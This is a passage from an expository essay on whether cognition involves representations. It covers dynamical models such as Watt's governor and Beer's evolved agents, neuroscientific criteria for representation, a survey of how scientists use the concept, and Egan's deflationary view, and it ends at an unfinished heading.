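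This explains why speeding up destroys only the antiphase pattern, and why the fingers do not switch back as soon as they slow down. Antiphase becomes stable again when b/a rises above 1/4, but the in-phase pattern is also stable, so fingers already in phase stay there. Someone trying to return to antiphase has to bring the fingers close enough to it. At b/a = 0.5, the fingers will settle into antiphase from anywhere within 60 degrees of it. At b/a = 0.26, just above the threshold, they have to be within about 16 degrees. This could be why people have to slow down a little further before they can resume the pattern.

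The equation also predicts that if an experimenter nudges one finger during antiphase movement, the fingers will recover more slowly the closer they are to the switch. At b = 0.5 the disturbance shrinks by about two thirds in one unit of time. At b = 0.3, much closer to the threshold, the same recovery takes five units.

In the model, the switch from one pattern to the other follows from a gradual change in one ratio. The model doesn't need the separate stored instructions for each pattern, or the rule for when to switch, that a computational theorist might have expected. Critics object that an equation like this only describes the behaviour. It also leaves out how the person understood the request to move the fingers in antiphase and decided to comply. An account of those abilities might still need representations.

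### Agents that learn and compare

Randall Beer and his colleagues have built simulated agents that perform tasks closer to what most people would call cognition. Each agent's behaviour depends on a small network of model neurons, which the researchers describe with coupled differential equations. A program starts with many different networks, keeps those that do best, varies them, and repeats this over many generations. The researchers don't specify how the network should solve the task.

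In a 2007 experiment by Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, the agents had to learn which of two smells went with edible food. An agent did well if it opened its mouth for edible food and kept it shut for inedible food. But the researchers sometimes swapped the smells without warning, so an agent that always responded to the same smell would eat inedible food. They allowed each agent up to six neurons, and the simplest agents that succeeded had three.

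They analysed one of these three-neuron agents in two stages. First they held its input fixed, as if a smell had appeared and never gone away, and found the attractors that the neurons' activity moved toward. Then they let the smells come and go, and recorded the activity at the end of each smell and each signal that the food was good or bad. The recorded points fell into a few clusters in state space, and the agent's movements between clusters formed two loops, one for each pairing of smell and food. If the agent ate something inedible, the bad-food signal could move it from one loop to the other. It didn't have to reach an attractor to switch, and waiting to settle into one would have slowed its response to the next smell.

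So researchers can use the equations to work out how a system learns from experience without assigning meanings to its states, but this does not show that assigning them would be a mistake. The loop the agent is in depends on which smell has recently gone with edible food, and it determines how the agent responds to the next smell. A representationalist can reasonably say that the loop represents the current pairing. The researchers themselves concluded that the circuits work by implementing finite state machines, which move among a limited number of states according to fixed rules. This is a standard computational description. Zednik (2011) argues more generally that some dynamical models describe mechanisms, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in those mechanisms as they would in any others.

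### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

The governor is simple enough that people agree about how it works, but they still disagree about whether it contains a representation. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to respond appropriately to that thing. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms is such a state. On Bechtel's account, a representation carries information about something for a user, which acts on that information. The arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve is the user. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt connected them with arms whose angle depends on the speed and can move the valve.

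Van Gelder objected that standard explanations of the governor never use the word "representation". Bechtel thinks this is only because the device is so simple. To explain it to someone who was puzzled, one would begin by pointing out that the arms register the speed. In any case, an explanation can rely on one thing standing in for another without using that word.

Van Gelder considered his deepest reason to be that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour. Wheeler defends this argument on the grounds that if a representation is an effect of what it represents, the angle does not qualify, because it is also a cause of the engine's speed. Bechtel answers that a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. The computing governor supports his answer, because everyone in the dispute agrees that its measurement of the speed is a representation, even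 though the measurement leads to a valve adjustment that changes the speed. Watt's device differs in that the influence runs both ways at every moment instead of in steps, but it is not obvious why this should matter to whether the angle stands in for the speed.

Van Gelder and Bechtel also disagree about error. Van Gelder pointed out that the angle of the arms matches the speed only when the whole system is steady. In the worked example, the arms are still at 37 degrees, the angle for a speed of 5 radians per second, just after the spindle speeds up to 6. The governor has to correct the speed at just these moments, so van Gelder concluded that a correlation between angle and speed could not explain its success. Bechtel treats the delay as a case of misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argues that what a state represents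 depends on how its user functions, not on how often the state is accurate. On this view, a detector for radiation leaks would represent leaks even if it only ever gave false alarms.

Bechtel's reply shows that the delay is compatible with representation, but not that there is an error. One could say that the angle accurately represents a mixture of recent speeds, just as the firing rate in the brightness circuit might record the recent past. The angle might even represent something other than speed. On Weinberger's analysis, the load determines how much steam the engine needs once it is running steadily, and therefore the angle at which the arms settle. The angle then carries information about the number of looms, which is what the valve has to match. Bechtel can answer that Watt included the arms to respond to speed. But that answer relies on the designer's purpose, so applying it to a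 brain requires something else to play that role.

The philosopher Anthony Chemero asked what the representational description adds once we have the equations. If the arms jam at 37 degrees, we can say that the valve now has the wrong information about the speed. But as with the brightness circuit, we can also calculate what will happen from the equations, without calling anything an error. We could answer Chemero by combining the two descriptions, so that the equations describe how a representation of speed changes over time. This removes the conflict, but it doesn't identify anything that the equations alone would fail to predict.

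The philosopher William Ramsey argues that a part can reliably respond to something, and have the job of doing so, without representing it. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, recounts two of Ramsey's examples. A gun's firing pin is designed to connect the trigger to the shot, but it does not represent the pulling of the trigger. When a man plants a tree for shade, its shadow changes length with the position of the sun, but he uses the shadow to keep cool, not as a sign of where the sun is. One could say the same about the arms of Watt's governor, which simply push a linkage.

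Tonneau thinks that van Gelder and Bechtel reached different conclusions because they had different concepts of representation. Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard complained in 2003 that cognitive science can't rely on core concepts that allow opposite conclusions about a device as simple as the governor. A critic of inner representations can accept Bechtel's conclusion. The blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) grants his point about the governor, but adds that his criteria are also met by ecological information, meaning patterns in light, sound and so on that an animal can use to guide its actions. If these patterns count as representations, then showing that behaviour depends on a representation does not show that the representation is in the brain.

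### Thinking about what isn't there

The engine acts on the governor at every moment, but people can think about things that are not affecting them. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) granted that the governor and some simple robots work without representations, but thought they succeed because a signal from the surroundings is always available to guide the response. They called a task "representation-hungry" if no such signal is available or the signals are too varied to use directly.

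Facchin illustrates both cases in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. Tomorrow morning's coffee is absent because it can't send any signal to the person buying the beans today. The pope's belongings, such as his ring, robes and staff, are abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense. Each can be seen, but no visible feature marks them all as the pope's. To respond to them as a group, a person seems to need some inner state that the sight of any of them can produce.

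Clark and Toribio give an example from macaque behaviour. When two macaques fight, the support of a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support those who groom her. Other macaques avoid fights with an animal they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Nothing they can now perceive shows that the grooming happened, so something in their brains must have preserved its effects. It is natural to describe this as a memory of who groomed whom.

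Facchin stresses that this is a challenge, not a proof. Clark and Toribio allowed that someone might explain such behaviour without representations, but thought that nobody had done so yet, and that it was therefore too early to reject representations in general. They borrowed a definition on which a representation stands in for something that is not reliably present. By that definition the governor's arms don't qualify, because the engine's speed is always present. So they conceded the example that Bechtel disputes, but denied that we can learn much from it about the rest of cognition.

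Chemero's question about what a representation adds to the equations also applies to the macaques. If we had equations that predicted which fights each macaque would avoid, a representationalist would have to say what we gain by calling one of the variables a memory. But this only partly answers Clark and Toribio's objection, which is that nobody has such equations.

Some researchers have tried to build such models for other tasks. In 2002, van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager handed people rods that got longer or shorter from trial to trial, and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The participants had to judge an action they had not performed. The results agreed with a dynamical model in which "yes" and "no" are attractors that become more or less stable as the length of the rod changes, much as the two patterns of finger movement do. This is progress toward an answer,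 but the participants could see the object and feel the rod, so only the action was absent.

Another of Beer's agents, which he studied with Williams, is closer to the case of the macaques. The agent watches an object fall. A second object then falls, and the agent has to catch it or avoid it depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. By then the first object is gone, so its size can affect the choice only through the state it left the agent's neurons in. Early in the second fall, all the agent's possible paths through state space head toward a single attractor. As the fall continues, this attractor is replaced by two, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the paths separate.

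Beer and Williams can describe all of this without treating any state as a representation. But they also used information theory to measure how much information the neurons' activity carried about the first object's size at each moment, and they regard the two kinds of analysis as complementary. A representationalist would say that the activity stands in for an object that is no longer there, which is what Clark and Toribio thought such tasks require. An antirepresentationalist would say that the first object changed the agent and that this change affects what the agent does next. The agent's success is evidence that a dynamical model can deal with an absent thing, but it doesn't settle whether the model does so without a representation.

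Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that examples of this kind cannot advance the debate. In their view, thinking about absent and abstract things requires representations only if more basic forms of cognition do. Beer's agent shows why one might believe this. Whether the lasting change in its neurons counts as a representation depends on what we require of a representation, which we also have to settle for the governor. But Clark and Toribio can reply that an engine's speed can keep correcting the angle of the governor's arms, whereas an object that has disappeared can't correct the agent's record of its size.

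Other antirepresentationalists have appealed to new types of environmental information, to Hegelian dialectics or to mechanisms that contain no representations. Facchin, who shares their view, admits that these attempts have not convinced their opponents. He instead argues that Clark and Toribio's challenge rests on a factually false assumption, namely that the information needed for such tasks is generally not available in the surroundings, so the agent has to supply it from within.

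His argument is plausible for someone buying coffee. Labels, signs and perhaps a shopping list can guide each step toward tomorrow's coffee, even though the coffee is absent. It is harder to see what could guide a macaque that avoids a fight because of grooming it saw some time ago. The two animals it saw grooming might still sit close together or treat each other differently from the rest of the group. If they don't, the observer's behaviour must depend on a lasting change inside it.

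## When a neural response counts as a representation

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that we should call an internal state a representation only if it does a job that a mere causal relay does not do. Philosophers call this the job description challenge. A bruise preserves the effect of a fall and affects how someone walks, but nobody thinks that it represents the fall. Similarly, grooming that a macaque saw last week can change its brain and so affect which fights it avoids, but this alone does not show that the change represents the grooming.

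Ramsey thinks that many of the states neuroscientists call representations are only relays, like the firing pin of a gun. A cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) fires when an edge appears in part of the scene, and this makes other cells fire. If a reliable response with further effects were enough for representation, much of the body would represent something. The pupil, for example, would represent brightness, because its width depends on the light and affects how the retina responds. A theory that accepted this result would be using "representation" as another word for a relay, and would no longer explain what Ramsey thinks is distinctive about representing. He allows that a map or model inside the head could count as a representation, because its user would rely on its likeness to the terrain.

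He also objects that it is unclear what the V1 cell's firing is about, since the firing depends on the edge of a table, but also on the image of that edge on the retina and on the activity of the cells in between. The Brains Blog's *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) replies that calling the firing a representation of the table's edge is a convenient way for neuroscientists to justify studying the distant cause and ignoring the intermediate ones. It compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. A bird flies south because shorter days affect its hormones, and also because birds that left before winter tended to survive. Biologists can study either cause without denying the other. The argument gives a good reason to be interested in table edges, but researchers could express that interest by writing that the cell responds to them.

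### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

On the usual view, something is a representation only if it can be wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge in the wrong place. Smoke carries information about a fire but doesn't represent it, because the smoke can't be wrong, although a person who sees it can draw the wrong conclusion. Philosophers call things like smoke and tree rings natural signs.

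Suppose a cell usually fires when an animal sees a face but sometimes fires when it sees a house. The response to the house is a mistake only if the firing represents a face even then. But the firing might instead represent "a face or a house", in which case the response to the house is correct. To call it a mistake, one needs a reason to rule out the second interpretation. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

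One possible reason to say that a cell represents one thing it responds to and not another is the function of the system it belongs to. People who press on their closed eyes see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, point out that scientists still say these cells represent light, since only their responses to light are conventionally related to visual processing. On this description, the spots are errors, which someone who knew only what made the cells fire could not have worked out. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) accordingly treat correlation with an object as only the first of four criteria for representing it, the second being that the representation has some causal impact on behaviour.

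### Four relations that researchers can test

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, start from the evidence that neuroscientists use when they argue about representations. Let s be the feature that a response may represent, such as whether a picture shows a face, and let r be the response of a cell or a population of cells. Let n be any other feature, such as the lighting. They distinguish four relations:

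- Sensitivity is how much of the uncertainty about the feature the response removes: I(s;r)/H(s).
- Specificity is how much of the variation in the response the feature accounts for: I(s;r)/H(r).
- Invariance is how little the other features affect the response once the feature of interest is fixed: 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s).
- Functionality is whether later processes in the brain use the information. It has no formula, because it is a causal relation.

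H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r|s) is the uncertainty about the response r that remains after learning the feature s.

Suppose that half of the pictures show faces and half show houses, and that a cell fires on 90% of face trials and 10% of house trials. Before looking at the cell, a researcher has one bit of uncertainty about the picture. If the cell fires, the picture is a face with probability 0.9, and if it stays silent, the picture is a house with probability 0.9. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is

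−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The cell's response removes 0.53 of the original bit of uncertainty, so its sensitivity is 0.53. A researcher who guessed "face" whenever the cell fired would be right 90% of the time, but a random guess would be right half the time.

A cell that fired on 10% of face trials and 90% of house trials would also have a sensitivity of 0.53. Sensitivity measures how well someone could infer the picture from the cell's response. It doesn't determine whether firing stands for a face or a house, so we can't use it to identify which responses are mistakes.

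In this example, the specificity is also 0.53, because the cell fires on half of all trials and so H(r) is one bit too. The two measures differ if the researcher adds a second cell that fires at random on half the trials. The pair carries the same information about faces as the first cell alone, so the sensitivity, which measures how well the feature can be inferred from the response, is still 0.53. But the pair's response has an entropy of two bits, so the specificity, which measures how well the response can be inferred from the feature, falls to 0.27.

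Both measures depend on which pictures the researcher chooses. If only one picture in ten shows a face, the first cell's sensitivity falls to 0.45 and its specificity to 0.31, although it responds to each kind of picture as before. Half of its firing now comes from houses because there are more of them. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, noting that stimuli with natural frequencies sometimes give higher estimates, but that researchers often need unnatural ones to separate features that normally occur together.

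Suppose that half the pictures of each kind are bright and half are dim. The cell fires on every bright face and 80% of dim faces, and on 20% of bright houses and no dim ones. Overall, it still fires on 90% of faces and 10% of houses. If we know only whether the picture is a face, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the cell fires. If we also know the lighting, 0.36 bits remain. The invariance is 0.36/0.47, or 0.77, so lighting accounts for 23% of the 0.47 bits.

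Another example shows why sensitivity alone is poor evidence of representation. A researcher looks for cells that represent whether an apple is ripe. Half the apples are red and half are green, and 90% of the red ones and 10% of the green ones are ripe. A cell that fires for every red apple and no green one has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53, the same as the face cell's sensitivity to faces. But among apples of the same colour, its sensitivity to ripeness is zero, because it does not distinguish ripe from unripe. Its invariance to colour is also zero. The cell responds to colour, and the researcher would discover this only by also measuring colour.

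A sensitivity of zero can also mislead. Suppose two cues each appear on half the trials, independently of each other, and a cell fires only when exactly one of them appears. A researcher who sees only the cell's response learns nothing about either cue individually, but one who also knows whether the second cue appeared can tell with certainty whether the first did. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the cell represents a combination of the cues and neither cue separately.

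A neural response can carry information about a stimulus and predict behaviour without playing a functional role in producing it. Suppose a person is deciding whether to eat an apple, and activity spills over from one brain area into another that plays no part in the decision. The second area then carries information about the apple and predicts whether the person will eat it, but preventing the spillover would not change the decision. The most direct test of functionality is to change the response while keeping the stimulus and task the same, for instance by stimulating the cells, and see whether behaviour changes.

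### Does passing the tests make something a representation?

Ramsey's firing pin does well on all four relations. It moves on almost every pull of the trigger and hardly ever otherwise, so it is sensitive and specific to pulls. It is invariant, since it moves in the same way whoever pulls the trigger, and functional, since removing it prevents the shot. If Ramsey is right that the pin doesn't represent the pull, a response can satisfy all four relations and still only relay its cause without representing it.

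Pohl and colleagues aim to systematise how neuroscientists study representations, and leave the question of what a representation is to philosophers. But they also want to help determine when the evidence for a representation is strong, and strong evidence should count against the alternatives. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, and Ramsey reply that the framework does not rule out the alternative that a response is only a "causal mediator". According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that this explanation brings the same benefits as a representational one. If a response to ripe apples leads someone to eat them, we can predict that blocking the response will change what the person eats, without calling it a representation. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend, for example, on how higher-level computations use the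 response.

Such a standard would probably exclude the pin, whose movement has only one use. A response to ripeness could lead a hungry person to eat the apple, a shopkeeper to lower its price and a painter to choose a darker red. Like a belief, it would combine with different goals to produce different actions. But these uses are all causal effects, so a sceptic could still describe the response as a mediator with many outputs. The word "representation" is more informative under the higher standard, but people could still describe the response without it.

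The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raises the opposite objection, that the framework leaves out a source of evidence. Scientists often infer that an unobserved state exists because it would explain what they observe. Sprevak and Fallon report that Aizawa thinks neuroscientists can justify belief in representations this way, without first finding activity that varies with a feature. This might help with the macaques, whose behaviour suggests a lasting record of grooming even if nobody has found the cells that store it. It does not answer Ramsey, though, because one could infer an unobserved relay in the same way.

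### Orientation in the visual cortex

Research on how V1 responds to the orientation of lines and edges provides evidence about all four relations. Researchers have repeatedly inferred the orientation of a striped pattern from the activity of V1 populations, so these populations are sensitive to orientation. They are less specific to it, because V1 also responds to contrast and to the width and exact position of the stripes. Some V1 cells, called complex cells, show a form of invariance because they respond to orientation in much the same way wherever the light and dark stripes fall.

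A V1 cell fires fastest at its preferred orientation, and that preference stays the same when the contrast changes. But the cell's firing rate changes with contrast, so a single cell's response is not invariant to contrast. In 2012, Berens and colleagues found that one can still infer orientation from a population of V1 cells in a way that does not depend on contrast.

Two cells together can distinguish orientations that one cell's firing rate leaves ambiguous. Suppose that, at full contrast, cell A fires at 50 Hz for a vertical line and 25 Hz for a line tilted by 20 degrees, that cell B does the reverse, and that halving the contrast halves every rate. Cell A then fires at 25 Hz both for a tilted line at full contrast and for a vertical line at half contrast, but cell B fires at 50 Hz in the first case and 12.5 Hz in the second. Whatever the contrast, A fires twice as fast as B for a vertical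 line and half as fast for a tilted one, so the ratio of their rates identifies the orientation.

To test functionality, researchers have asked whether V1 activity predicts what an animal reports. Nienborg and Cumming trained monkeys to report orientation with eye movements. On some trials the image contained no oriented signal, but the activity of single V1 cells predicted the monkey's answer better than chance. Walker and colleagues later predicted monkeys' classifications from the activity of V1 populations, even when the stimulus was identical across trials. The image could not have caused these differences in behaviour, so Pohl and colleagues take the results to suggest that random fluctuations in V1 caused them.

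That reading is plausible, but a signal from elsewhere in the brain, such as an expectation about the next answer, might influence both V1 and the eye movement. Pohl and colleagues describe a study in which activity related to a person's choice fed back into early visual areas, and they accept that observations alone can't exclude a hidden common cause. The evidence is stronger for the direction of motion, because stimulating cells in visual area MT shifts what monkeys report.

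Pohl and colleagues also explain how one might identify a misrepresentation. If a line is tilted by 30 degrees and a person reports 25, researchers who know how later areas read the V1 response can check what it stood for on that trial. V1 misrepresented the line if its response stood for 25 degrees, whereas something went wrong later if it stood for 30. These cases call for different experiments, so the semantic description helps to locate the fault here. A sceptic can instead say of the first case that V1 produced the response that normally follows a line at 25 degrees, which locates the fault equally well but describes the response as unusual rather than wrong.

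Evidence about the four relations can also count against a claim. Damage to the parietal cortex impairs people's ability to deal with the number of items in a group, and cells there respond to that number in monkeys. But Harvey and colleagues found that the number to which parts of this region respond most strongly depends on the size of the items. The region may represent a mixture of number and size, or it may represent number specifically only when the task requires it. Researchers disagree about which is right, but both sides accept that invariance matters, as Pohl and colleagues point out.

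### Codes for the experimenter and codes for the brain

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) that a correlation between spikes and a stimulus does not show that the brain uses a code. Neuroscientists often write that neurons encode a feature, as if spikes were messages to the brain about the world.

His first argument is that what researchers call a code usually depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't carry. For example, if an experimenter shows every line at full contrast, cell A fires at 25 Hz only when the line is tilted. The experimenter can then read 25 Hz as a code for a tilt of 20 degrees, but only because the contrast is fixed. The rest of the brain receives the spikes without information about the contrast, which varies all the time outside the laboratory.

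The second cell removes this ambiguity, and Berens and colleagues' result suggests that real populations can do the same. This weakens Brette's first argument, at least for orientation and contrast, but it doesn't show that any later area compares the two cells. Pohl and colleagues make a similar distinction between two uses of decoding models, which infer a stimulus from neural activity. Researchers can use the most powerful model available if they only want to know how much information is present, but to learn how the brain uses the activity, they need a model of what later cells do.

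Brette's second argument is that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its elements stand for. An experimenter can compare the spikes with the line on the screen, but the animal has no separate access to the line. It has to learn about the world from how its sensory signals relate to one another and to its own movements. The argument resembles Harnad's complaint about a dictionary in an unknown language, but it concerns spikes instead of symbols.

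Finally, Brette argues that coding misrepresents causes in the brain. An experimenter may count a cell's spikes over half a second and average the count over many trials, but no other cell receives that average. Each spike acts on other cells at a particular moment, and their activity soon affects the first cell in return. He thinks it is a mistake to describe this loop as a one-way series of steps from stimulus to code to action. Van Gelder made much the same point about the steam engine and its governor.

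In their commentary *Codes, functions, and causes* (2019), David Barack and Andrew Jaegle argue that Brette misdescribes the causal claims involved. Scientists often take a complex system apart in thought and study one relation at a time, which Barack and Jaegle defend as a coherent and essential way to build models of the brain. An engineer could disconnect Watt's governor from the steam valve, turn the spindle at several fixed speeds and record the angle of the arms each time. The results would be true and useful even though, in the working engine, the arms also affect the speed. The engineer would go wrong only by leaving out that effect when explaining the whole engine.

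This reply defends the study of codes as a method. It does not show that any particular correlation is part of a code the brain uses, which would require experiments on what happens downstream. There is less disagreement on that point than the exchange suggests. Pohl and colleagues, who include Barack, cite Brette to support their claim that functionality has to be tested causally.

### What researchers call a representation

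Pohl and colleagues think neuroscientists implicitly agree about what characterizes representation. Favela and Machery, in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), looked for such agreement by asking researchers to apply the concept. Of the 736 people who completed their survey, they analysed the answers of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who met their criteria.

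Participants read short accounts of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures of faces and other things. They then rated six descriptions of that activity on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three were semantic (the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it), two were causal (the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it), and the last was that the activity carries information about the stimulus.

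Favela and Machery ran four studies and preregistered the hypotheses and methods of each. In the first, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area, but their ratings barely differed. In the second, the brain area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. Psychologists were slightly more willing to say that it represented faces when it responded only to faces (a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations), but there was no clear effect for neuroscientists.

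The third study compared two brain areas whose activity correlated with faces, only one of which belonged to a larger network for recognising them. Favela and Machery found no evidence that this difference affected whether participants called the activity a representation. In the fourth study, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would agree that this activity was mistaken, but neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it an error.

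Near the end of the survey, the great majority in all three fields answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?" But in the first study, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the neural activity represented the stimulus, and their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They remained uncertain in the next two studies. They were much more willing to say that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

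Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise. They also suggest that scientists, who seem unwilling to say that a brain response is wrong, may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. If so, some disputes may be impossible to resolve, such as whether the activity in motor areas when someone thinks about a hammer is part of the person's concept of a hammer or a side effect.

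Participants may also have answered neutrally out of scientific caution, because a correlation between an area's activity and a set of pictures is weak evidence of representation by Pohl and colleagues' standards. Caution explains the third study less well, because participants were told that the area was part of a network for recognising faces and this did not change their answers. But they were not told that changing the area's activity would change what people recognised, which is the kind of evidence Pohl and colleagues value most.

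An area's response to a house also might not be a mistake, because it could be a normal part of a pattern that later areas read correctly. In the example of the four pictures, every neuron responded to every picture, and none of those responses was an error. A reader of Favela and Machery's *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what the brain is doing before saying it has made a mistake. The reply conceded that the data can't rule out that the response is normal, but added that the area is well known for its role in processing faces, so a response to a house does look out of place.

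### Whether an imprecise concept can be useful

Favela and Machery (2023) proposed either making the concept of representation more precise or eliminating it. Richmond (2023) replied in a commentary that neither remedy follows from their survey. Participants had to sort brain responses into representations and other things, but a concept can help scientists without being used to classify anything. For example, engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would reveal very little about why those equations are useful. Researchers who study misinformation as a virus likewise borrow models from epidemiology without thinking that rumours are viruses.

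Richmond does not claim to have shown that the concept of representation is useful. Psychologists who study the concept of function give people either a functional or a mechanistic description of something and compare the resulting predictions and generalisations. Neuroscientists could test whether the concept of representation is useful in the same way, by giving people either a semantic or a causal description of one circuit. If the semantic description led to better predictions about new stimuli, that would be a reason to keep it, even if nobody could define a representation.

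The comparison with traffic is limited because engineers know that traffic isn't a fluid, whereas most of the survey's participants said that cognition does involve representations. They may have meant that people think about things, not that any particular neural response is a representation. But if some of them believe that brains literally contain representations, they use the concept to describe the brain as well as to borrow models for it. It is then reasonable to ask which neural responses are representations.

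Favela and Machery have since become more tolerant of imprecision. They called an earlier version of their article *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022). The *Precis* adds a third option: accepting that some concepts are useful partly because they are vague. Biologists in different fields mean somewhat different things by "gene", and a stricter definition might make it harder for them to work together. In a discussion published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Machery doubted that philosophers can reform a scientific concept from outside, while Favela still preferred to get rid of the term.

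Krakauer, who took part in the same discussion, objects to this tolerance. In *Where did real representations go*, he calls it "a sad fate" for a deep and important concept. He thinks people undoubtedly have mental representations, such as plans and thoughts, which can be lost in diseases like Alzheimer's. In his view, neuroscientists usually mean only that activity carries information about something, and using the same word for both makes it seem that they have begun to explain thought. He suspects that their choice of word depends on the part of the nervous system they study. Few would say that a sensor in a muscle represents the muscle's position, but many would use the word for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Machery pointed out that one could test this by analysing published papers.

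The philosopher Rosa Cao answered that there is nothing wrong with using "representation" in several ways as long as people keep them apart. Machery worried that even a nearly empty use of the word draws researchers toward some kinds of explanation and away from others, including dynamical models. Egan suggested that the term connects a causal theory with the abilities it is meant to explain, which would make the term useful even if the theory does not need it.

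Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give a different defence of imprecision. They think that neuroscientists use "representation" for whatever will eventually explain abilities like perception and memory, and that nobody yet knows whether this will be the activity of single cells, the dynamics of networks or something else. So a strict definition would be premature and might lead scientists to abandon promising research. They still reject uses of the term that serve only social or professional purposes.

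A reader of their essay objected that no number of correlations with firing rates could establish what a response is about. The two face cells with opposite responses support this objection, since they carry exactly the same amount of information. But the effects of a response are also evidence. If later areas respond to a cell's firing as they do to other signs of a face, and the animal acts accordingly, there is some reason to say that the firing stands for a face. A critic who thinks a stand-in must do more than this is raising Ramsey's challenge again, and has to specify what else it should do.

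## Whether content belongs to the theory or is only a gloss on it

Frances Egan thinks no further fact about a cell's causes and effects could make its firing be about a face. In her view, neuroscientists can explain how people recognise faces without settling what the firing is about, and they talk about its content because it is useful to do so. She developed this position over several decades and set it out most fully in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

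In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan reduces the account to three claims: no special relation has to hold between a neural state and what it is about; a state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose. Stich wanted psychologists to drop meanings, but Egan thinks they have good reasons to keep mentioning them.

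### Vehicles and numbers

The wires in the adding circuit are meant to be at 0 or 5 volts, but real voltages vary a little, so a wire might be at 4.9 volts on one occasion and 5.1 on another. Egan first groups the physical states that have the same effects, so that 4.9 and 5.1 volts both count as "high". She calls this grouping the realization function. A second mapping, the interpretation function, assigns numbers to the groups, as in her adding machine.

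The grouped states are the vehicles, and they cause what the circuit does. Egan compares them to genes. Biologists group stretches of molecules into genes by the proteins they help to produce and ignore many of the molecules' chemical details, but genes are still real.

Egan calls the numbers mathematical content, and she calls content about the world cognitive content. If a farmer uses the circuit to add the sheep in two fields, an output may have the mathematical content 5 and the cognitive content *five sheep*. If a shopkeeper uses it to add coins, the same output still has the mathematical content 5, but its cognitive content is *five coins*.

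### Marr's filter

Egan's main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision (1982). Marr described a filter that works on the pattern of light in the eye and helps to find the places where the light changes sharply. As Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content*, he held that the theoretically important description of the filter is mathematical:

output = ∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the light intensity at each point of the image. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and G ∗ I replaces each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives of the result in the horizontal and vertical directions, so it measures how the slope of the intensity is changing.

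A single row of eight points shows how the filter works. The smoothing gives each point a weight of one half and each of its two neighbours a weight of one quarter. The Laplacian adds the values of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the value of the point itself.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
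| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between the fourth and fifth points, where the light intensity jumps. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. Some retinal cells do something similar. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, describes a cell that fires faster when the centre of its patch is bright and the surround is dark, slower when this is reversed, and at its usual rate when the whole patch is evenly lit.

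The calculation is defined without reference to edges. In our surroundings, sharp changes in light usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in a surface or its illumination, so finding them helps us see what is where. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved very differently, even if its zero-crossings were no use for finding objects there. If the eight numbers were the loudness of eight neighbouring pitches, the same steps would find where loudness changes sharply.

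Reaching is a second example. Suppose your hand is two units right and one unit forward of a fixed point, and a cup is five units right and five forward of it. Subtracting (2, 1) from (5, 5) gives (3, 4), which is how far the hand has to move in each direction. Egan compares this with a sailor who knows the distance and bearing of both the ship and a buried treasure from the home port. The sailor can find the right course by the same subtraction.

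For Egan, the theory proper therefore includes the function a system computes and the structures and processes that compute it. It also includes an "ecological component", which covers facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes in light usually come from the boundaries of objects. Saying that the filter's output *represents* an edge adds a gloss, her term for an informal characterisation.

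### What the gloss is for

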